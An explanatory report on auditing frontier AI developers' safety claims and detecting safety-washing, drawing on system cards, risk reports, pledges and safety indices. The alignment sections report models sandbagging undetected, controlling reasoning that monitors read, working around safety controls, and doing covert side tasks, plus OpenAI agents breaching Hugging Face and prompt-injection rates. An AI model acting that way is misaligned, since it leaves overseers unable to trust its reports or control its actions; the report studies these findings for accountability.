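# Auditing AI Developers' Safety Claims and Detecting Safety-Washing

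## What do AI developers claim about safety, and what does it take to check a claim?

Frontier developers, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. With each new model, they publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps a stated risk within stated limits. Customers, insurers and legislators rely on these claims, but hardly any of them can test them because the company that made the claim holds most of the evidence.

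Other industries usually handle this problem with audits, in which someone outside the company examines the evidence and reports whether it supports the company's account. Proposals for auditing AI developers tend to involve several groups, such as independent evaluators, governments, standard-setters, insurers and civil society organizations. These audits are meant partly to expose safety-washing, which is presenting a developer, a product or a line of research as safer, or more focused on safety, than the evidence warrants. How well an audit can do this depends a good deal on the kind of claim the auditor has to check.

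### The documents

A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why it judges that risk acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company publishes a system card with every model and periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models.

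Anthropic piloted its risk report format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at very low but not negligible. The company released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Later reports are structured as formal arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rests on numbered claims. Claim 1 covers what to expect given earlier models and the incentives in training, Claim 2 covers the results of alignment tests, and Claim 3 is that the model could not have undermined those tests.

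This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to supply safety cases. The format helps a checker see which claims depend on others. If Claim 3 fails, for instance, the good test results behind Claim 2 become much weaker evidence.

### Capabilities, safeguards and company rules

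Some claims are about what a model can do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic has determined that this model does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model would cross it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic asked experts to work out attack scenarios with the model's help and to rate its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model the top score.

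Another of Anthropic's exercises produced contrary evidence. Five biologists with PhDs, two working as plant disease specialists and three as generalists, worked with AI experts to plan a defence against an imaginary crop pathogen. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in that scenario, and it holds its CB-2 verdict with some uncertainty.

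One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that the testers couldn't get the model to do it with the tools and time they had. To confirm a claim of inability, an outsider needs experts in the field, plenty of time and a version of the model without its trained refusals, which only the developer can supply. The outsider also needs to examine the threshold closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's earlier threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" a team trying to make them, and the company concedes in its August 2026 risk report that its models may be able to do so.

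Developers also claim that their safeguards resist attacks. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse) for Fable 5.1. The evidence for such a claim comes from attacks on the model, and outsiders have some of it because anyone with an account can attack a released product. Interpreting the results requires knowing how many tries an attacker gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its model has a success rate of 99.79% against indirect prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file to hijack the model), up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred of them would still get through at least once about 19% of the time, down from 98%.

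A safeguard also has to be running, and outsiders can seldom see whether it is. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons, had not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. No test of the public product could have revealed this gap. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. The software flag that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts for the affected traffic, which it did with another Claude model. Staff then read a sample of the deliberate test attacks and all 62 high-risk conversations that came from neither those attacks nor Anthropic's own teams. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk its models had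 posed in February from very low to low.

Some safety claims are about whether a company follows its own rules. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on internal use of Astra. It says it paused noncompliant workloads until they complied. In principle, this is the easiest kind of claim to check, because it concerns past events that should have left records. A checker would want a list of the workloads, the times each one stopped and restarted, and conversations with the engineers who would know about exceptions. OpenAI controls access to all of this. Without a company's help, outsiders can check only the promises it fulfils in public, such as Anthropic's commitment to publish the findings of its risk evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks.

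### Why alignment claims are the hardest

An alignment claim is a claim that a model tends to pursue what its developers and users intend and tends not to deceive or subvert them. OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of its evidence is a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

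That is a comparison between two models on the same tasks, and the evidence suits it reasonably well. But most people want to know whether the model will behave in situations that nobody has tried. If Astra had drawn no flags at all, we could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on tasks of that sort was below about 3 in 54,000, or 1 in 18,000, provided that the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing. The result would set no limit on its failure rate for other sorts of tasks. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a similar caution to the card, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

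A model may be able to evade its monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and that under adversarial testing it could underperform on purpose without detection. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions and found no long-horizon deception. But the model is also among the most capable the company has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, the monitoring results are somewhat weaker evidence of safety. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave differently during the test.

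When a developer states that its filters were running or that a workload stopped, the evidence to settle the claim ought to exist, and the developer has it. Alignment claims differ in kind because they concern behaviour in untried situations, for which no amount of access would let an auditor collect the deciding evidence, since it does not exist yet. An auditor can still ask whether the developer's confidence fits the tests it ran. Anthropic's confidence shifted in August 2026, when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

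### What counts as an audit, and who performs it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Counting how often Astra resists hidden instructions is an example. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as whether OpenAI's workloads really stopped. Assessment covers either or both.

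An audit is a more demanding assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines the evidence to establish whether claims are accurate or whether the company meets the relevant standards. A developer could report every evaluation score correctly and still fail an audit if it had tested one version of a model and released another. Audits differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking, and the paper grades them by assurance level.

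Auditors also distinguish checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, someone with a business interest in the result examines the company, typically a customer inspecting a supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner is an organisation independent of both. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and that much of the testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind is also done in-house.

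In-house testing has advantages because a company's staff know the system and can find a weakness during training, then change the safeguards before release. But their employer also wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outside testers are more credible but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. When they get access, they can help make a model safer. Before some releases, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

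### Why publication does not settle the matter

Developers could publish more of the evidence for their safety claims than they do, but even a willing developer would have good reason to withhold some of it. A detailed account of how a model might contribute to a chemical weapon, or of how a filter recognises an attack, would help attackers, and other details are valuable to competitors.

Readers of a public report cannot tell a justified omission from a convenient one. Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August risk report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had given a Claude model access to internal records and asked it to review the draft. The model's review rated the incident among the most informative about alignment and recommended including an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted.

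Other evidence is public but means little without expert interpretation. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not, so the score is a poor measure of real danger and could be too high or too low.

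Expert review can also change the verdict on a whole argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its company-wide risk report that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR studied that section with the help of non-public material and concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's finding concerns the argument, so the risk may still be very low. A customer or legislator with only the published text would have had difficulty reaching the same finding.

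### From verifiable claims to outside testing

By 2020 many AI companies had adopted ethical principles, and critics accused them of "ethics washing" because outsiders could not tell whether the companies acted on them. In response, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge by evidence and argument, a looser standard than mathematical proof. The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the technology, laws and institutions behind an aircraft rather than on the manufacturer's publicity.

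The first of ten recommendations from Brundage and colleagues was a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Others included rewards for people who find safety flaws, and audit trails, which are records of how a developer built and deployed a system. Brundage and colleagues conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. They also thought that verification would not be enough unless governments and standards bodies aligned developers' incentives with the public interest.

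Early practice fell well short of this. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. Some people took this work for an audit, but METR later said it was not one. The testers had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the responsibility to report their findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected their results to inform the release decision. Their access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. By OpenAI's account, they could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which solved problems better and could handle longer texts. METR described the exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations. The same tests might have formed part of an audit if METR had had fuller access, a right to publish and a formal role in the release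 decision.

Outside assessment has since expanded. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements to give METR and three other organisations access to internal models and systems, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

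## What is safety-washing?

The critics who accused AI companies of "ethics washing" adapted the term from "greenwashing," which means presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, when the hotels often mainly wanted to save money.

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI alignment. It predicted that as the field attracted more money and people, more of those people would have reason to exaggerate how much their work helped. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018, so it may predate the post. Vaintrob (2023) gave a similar warning in *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company might, for instance, adopt whichever approach to safety suits it,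 talk about safety when it means that its model is unbiased and polite, or publicise a safety team that has little power. If the public gives the company credit for safety anyway, the company has less reason to work on it.

In November 2023, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and critics soon called the whole event safety-washing. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that world leaders had lent their authority to methods that have little to do with safety engineering, such as training a model to give more acceptable answers. Safety engineers study how software interacts with its users, other equipment and its surroundings, and they have long known that more reliable software is not necessarily safer.

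Vaintrob and Dobbe both used the term "safety-washing", but from nearly opposite positions. Vaintrob worried that companies would neglect the dangers of very powerful AI, while Dobbe thought that talk of such dangers drew attention away from harms that AI systems already cause. Whether a critic accuses a company of safety-washing therefore depends partly on what the critic counts as safety.

### Companies and research

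Safety-washing can mean that a company, model or safeguard looks safer than it is, or that someone presents capability research, which makes AI more powerful, as safety research. The post *Safetywashing* gives the example of a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The company's reasoning, as the post reconstructs it, was that the work would gather feedback about what people want from AI. The post guesses that the project would do more harm than good, but does not draw on conversations with anyone at the company.

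The two kinds of charge require different evidence. An auditor with enough access can find out whether a company's filters work. But the company's records could not have settled the dispute about software interfaces, because both sides could agree on what the company was doing and still disagree about whether it made AI safer. Researchers can get some evidence on such disputes by checking whether scores on a safety benchmark simply rise with a model's general ability.

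One reader of Vaintrob's post worried that the term "safety-washing" could be used to attack people with different priorities. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but researchers do not agree on the right approach to AI safety. A researcher who doubts that AI threatens human survival and works on faulty medical systems instead is still making AI safer. Vaintrob accepted the point and had already suggested more specific terms, such as "existential safety" for work on threats to humanity's survival. Critics can also avoid the problem by naming the claim they object to and the evidence it lacks.

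### The parts of the charge

A complete accusation of safety-washing has four parts: a claim, a gap between the claim and the evidence, an audience that relies on the claim, and a benefit to whoever makes it. Suppose a developer announces that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, but it has tested them only in English. The gap is that these tests don't show whether the filters work in other languages. The audience might be an insurer that cannot run its own tests, and the benefit might be a lower premium for the developer.

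The gap is between what the developer claims and what its evidence supports, whether or not the claim is true. Even if the filters worked well in every language, the developer would still have claimed more than it knew. METR found a gap of this sort in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Conversely, a developer can describe its evidence fairly and still turn out to be wrong.

People disagree about whether the developer must also intend to mislead. Those who require intent can point out that "washing" suggests a cover-up, so most listeners will hear an accusation of dishonesty. A critic who cannot show dishonesty could simply say that the developer overclaimed. (The legal test of deception is a separate matter.)

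*Safetywashing*, on the other hand, notes that people who earnestly care about the environment probably put up some of those hotel signs, though hotels might care less about water if it were cheaper. Similarly, a developer's managers might promote the optimists on its staff and publish what they write. The developer's claims would then drift away from the evidence without anyone lying, and the public would be as badly informed as if someone had lied. Auditors can also compare a claim with the evidence much more easily than they can establish what someone meant. A definition that doesn't require intent to deceive therefore seems to me more useful for an audit, but anyone who adopts it should make clear that calling a claim safety-washing doesn't imply that someone lied.

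### Errors, omissions and vague claims

If safety-washing doesn't require intent, it is harder to distinguish from honest error. One sign is whether a developer's errors all make its models look safer, since some innocent errors should make them look more dangerous than they are. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) concedes that its evidence since then has been ambiguous, so the company may have been too cautious. Another sign is what a developer does when it discovers a mistake. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters and raised its estimate of the risk.

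A sincere claim can also rest on a bad test. Suppose a developer measures honesty with questions the model has already seen in training, the model does well, and the developer sincerely announces that the model is honest. People who think safety-washing requires intent would call this an error. Others would call it safety-washing if nobody had checked whether there was good reason to trust the test. Both groups should call it safety-washing if the developer keeps quoting the score after an outsider has demonstrated the flaw.

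Selective reporting is harder to spot than a false claim because every published statement may be true. For example, a developer might run twenty tests and publish only the twelve that its model passed, benefiting when readers assume they have seen all the important results. This is safety-washing if the missing results would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion. Leaving out instructions that would help an attacker is not safety-washing, provided the developer still reports the result.

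Dobbe compares AI developers to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered staff to retest peanuts that had tested positive for salmonella until they got a negative result. Nine people died, and a court sentenced the executive to 28 years in prison. Retesting misleads because tests sometimes miss contamination. If a test detects it 80% of the time and each test is independent, ten tests of a contaminated batch will produce at least one clean result about 89% of the time. That result means very little unless the reader knows about the other nine tests.

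Vague claims are a different problem, because a claim with no definite meaning cannot go beyond the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic had committed to "ASL-3" security, which its policy required for models above a certain capability level. Some people thought this meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Others thought it meant a much easier standard, which Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets even without some of the special controls it built.

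Anthropic settled part of the question in May 2025, the month it put the safeguards into effect, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. Its reason, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This may well be right, but a customer who had read only that Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard could easily have imagined stronger protection than the company was offering. Vagueness becomes safety-washing when a company knows that its audience has taken the stronger meaning and does not correct it.

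### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A promise concerns the future, so breaking it does not prove that it was misleading when the company made it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 committed the company to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026.

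The pledge had always contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the exception initially covered only an extreme emergency. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections, but required the company to then press the US government for action.

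Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also do so if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry many of the stricter measures it once required of itself. It also publishes regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

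Anthropic mainly argues that risk depends on what all developers do. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted. Anthropic adds that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own.

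Another reason Karnofsky gives is that the old policy created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. But if he is right about the pressure, the strict pledge gave the company a motive to understate the risk.

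Critics reply that people had relied on the pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay from April 2026, argues that Anthropic broke important promises and made future trust and coordination harder. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once rebuked a critic for suggesting that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Habryka nonetheless considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he would still hold the company accountable. The essay thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance.

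Withdrawing the pledge brought Anthropic's public claims closer to what it intended to do, so the withdrawal was not safety-washing. The charge is more plausible for the period before the withdrawal, when many people believed the pledge and Anthropic gained goodwill from it. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. His admission is good evidence that what people believed differed from what the pledge said, but weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive. Whether the old pledge counts as safety-washing therefore depends largely on whether the term requires intent to deceive.

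Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Policies that exist only on paper

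A company's policy can be in force and still do little for safety. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling. Either the policy does not change what people do, or it changes what they do without improving the outcome.

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy contains evidence for and against decoupling. He believes the policy made the company's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. That work required busy people in many departments to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared public goal. Its effect on security was mixed. Staff worked hard to limit how quickly data could leave the company's systems, which makes models harder to steal, but Karnofsky worries that they neglected more ordinary measures that would have helped against many threats. The requirements for future, more powerful models seemed so daunting that the earlier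 urgency disappeared. He also warns that when staff consider a safeguard unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

Karnofsky has inside knowledge of the company, but he had argued for the new policy for about a year, so he had some reason to emphasise the old one's faults. Decoupling can also happen by accident, as with Anthropic's inactive filters. It becomes safety-washing when a company advertises a policy as protection without good evidence that it works. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a policy works from its text, so they need records of what staff did and what happened as a result.

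### When the audit is part of the problem

A developer whose own claims are not widely trusted can hire an auditor to support them. Audit-washing occurs when a weak audit makes a weak claim more credible. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) examines this problem in algorithmic systems generally. According to HCLTech's summary of their findings in *AI audit washing*, a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst distracts from or even excuses the harms it should reduce. Goodman and Trehu still think audits could hold companies to account if governments and auditors defined them better.

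The word "audit" covers so many activities that readers may not know what an auditor did. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) describes the practice as muddled and imprecise. METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude caused this kind of confusion. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2025) argues that internal auditing easily becomes safety-washing. It favors external audits but says they need credible standards, which the industry cannot supply alone.

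Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an auditor's strictness matters. The key quantity is how much more often the evidence turns up when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose that there are 1,000 developers and that half of them have adequate safeguards. Without further evidence, the chance that any one developer's safeguards are adequate is 50%. Suppose also that 95% of the adequate developers say that their safeguards are adequate, and so do 80% of the inadequate ones. The chance that a developer who makes the claim is telling the truth is then:

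(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

The claim raises the reader's confidence by only about four percentage points. The table compares the claim with passes from a strict auditor and a lenient one. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Adequate developers, out of 500 | Inadequate developers, out of 500 | Chance that safeguards are adequate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The developer claims adequacy | 475 | 400 | 54% |
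| The developer passes a strict audit | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| The developer passes a lenient audit | 450 | 350 | 56% |

Both auditors pass 90% of adequate developers, but the strict auditor passes 20% of inadequate ones and the lenient auditor passes 70%. A pass from the lenient auditor is therefore hardly better evidence than the developer's own word. A reader who mistakes the lenient auditor for the strict one will be 82% confident that a developer who passed is adequate, when the evidence supports only 56% confidence.

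Almost every developer makes the claim because staying silent would look bad, even though making the claim earns little credit. In the same figures, 25 developers with adequate safeguards and 100 with inadequate ones stay silent, so a reader should put the chance that a silent developer has adequate safeguards at 20%.

An auditor's overall pass rate gives readers some evidence of how strict it is. In this example, the strict auditor passes 55% of all developers and the lenient one passes 80%. A high pass rate does not prove that an auditor is lenient, because most of its clients might have adequate safeguards. But if an auditor has never failed anyone, readers need some other reason to believe it would fail a developer whose safeguards were inadequate.

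## How can outsiders detect safety-washing from public evidence?

Most people who rely on a developer's safety claim will never see an audit of it, but with patience they can learn a fair amount from system cards, published policies, news reports and the company's past promises. They can trace a claim back to the tests behind it, compare old promises with later conduct, or score many companies against the same criteria. In each case they are looking for a gap between claim and evidence, which they can do without establishing anyone's intent.

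### Tracing a claim to its evidence

A reader tracing a safety claim first writes down exactly what the developer claims, then finds the test meant to support it. The reader checks which version of the model was tested, compares the result with the developer's threshold, and looks for what is missing. Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do not cross its CB-2 threshold is a good claim to practise on.

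The claim covers only whether the model could replace top specialists in work on a novel weapon. It does not cover help with a known weapon, so shortening the verdict to "safe against bioweapons" changes the claim.

Part of the evidence is the biologists' median rating of 2 out of 4 for the model's contribution to attack scenarios. The median would be 2 whether every biologist gave a 2 or just under half of them gave a 3. The second case would be more worrying, so readers need the full spread of ratings, the number of experts and the rating that would have counted as crossing the threshold. The crop-pathogen exercise suggests a greater risk, because the generalists largely kept up with the specialists. It was small, but it is directly relevant to whether a model can stand in for a specialist.

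Testers should use a copy of Fable without trained refusals to check claims about what the model can do, and the released version to check claims about what the public can get from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, credits the leading developers with testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack those refusals.

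Anthropic also changed the threshold. It concedes that its models may meet its earlier test of "significantly help", so the same model might have crossed the old threshold while staying below the new one. The new threshold may track the danger better, but a reader who compares only the verdicts would not know that it had changed.

Outsiders usually get stuck because companies haven't disclosed enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Companies often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat their tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. For the CB-2 claim, a reader would also want to know how long the experts had with the model and how well they would have done without it.

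Anthropic's verdict holds up fairly well here because the company published the awkward result and admits some uncertainty. If it had published only the verdict and the median, the charge of safety-washing would be much stronger.

To check a claim that one product is safer than another, outsiders need results from the same test run on both. The Future of Life Institute accuses companies of "safety-washing" when they promote their products as safer than the alternatives but the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

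Tracing takes expertise and a lot of time. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated his website on companies' safety claims in September 2025, according to the institute.

### Comparing promises with conduct

To track a commitment, an outsider saves a dated copy, notes its conditions and who decides whether they apply, and waits for an event that tests it. The outsider then looks for evidence of what the company did. If the company has changed the wording, the outsider also checks whether it did so before or after the event, and whether it told anyone.

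Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause was relatively easy to track because the company kept a changelog. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's updated framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that voluntary safety rules have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

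Over the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that all of this support depends on several companies in several countries stopping at once, on terms everyone can verify. Dated documents can show that a company added such a condition, but not whether the condition is an excuse or a more honest account of what the company would have done anyway.

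Sometimes a company keeps the wording of a promise while the audience imagines something stronger. For example, a company that promises "testing before deployment" may test a model before releasing it but after its own staff have used it widely. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, and this exposed it to a criticism that the others may equally deserve.

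The most systematic study of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues built a detailed rubric from eight commitments that leading AI companies made from 2023, and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

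A zero there means the researchers found no qualifying public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. The study is therefore better evidence that the public cannot confirm companies kept the promise than that 11 of them broke it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded the companies in the domains they knew and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

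| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

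Small movements in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute still gives it a C+ in one place in the text. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The institute has also added two indicators since the winter edition, on military use and on major safety incidents, which may account for part of any change. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss. The graders criticised xAI for gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities and for reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors.

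The experts were harshest on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. They were also unhappy with outside testing. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its own evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers.

The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. Most of its money comes from a cryptocurrency donation that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering its survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A careful developer could reasonably reject that call and would lose credit for it. Mistral, which makes open models that users can download and modify, came last. It said that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according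 to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The graders relied mainly on public documents and used the survey to fill gaps. Much of that public record also comes from the companies, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### The transparency index and SaferAI's ratings

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies only on what they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover topics such as training data, water use, risk tests and whistleblower protection. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before.

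That fall is less clear than it looks because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made others stricter and added companies that had not taken part before. But some companies did become less open on particular points. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

The transparency index depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. All 13 could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the scores by an average of 9.7 points. Some responses corrected mistakes, but companies with staff to spare for the correspondence have an advantage. The researchers disclose that one of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

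SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe a version that applies 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, to 12 companies. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the principle, and 100% means exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In July 2025, Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

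SaferAI grades published frameworks, so it doesn't need companies to answer a survey. But a company can do good safety research and still score badly if it makes few written commitments. SaferAI's founder criticized Google for this.

### Do the raters agree?

Two researchers separately scored every indicator in the transparency index and agreed 89.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The average score before the companies replied was about 31 out of 100, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The researchers' agreement was about three-quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, which is good for questions that require some judgement.

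Nobody can do this calculation for the AI Safety Index because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Its published comments suggest real differences. In one domain, reviewers complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", but in another they credited its framework with providing for outside reviews of its risk reports.

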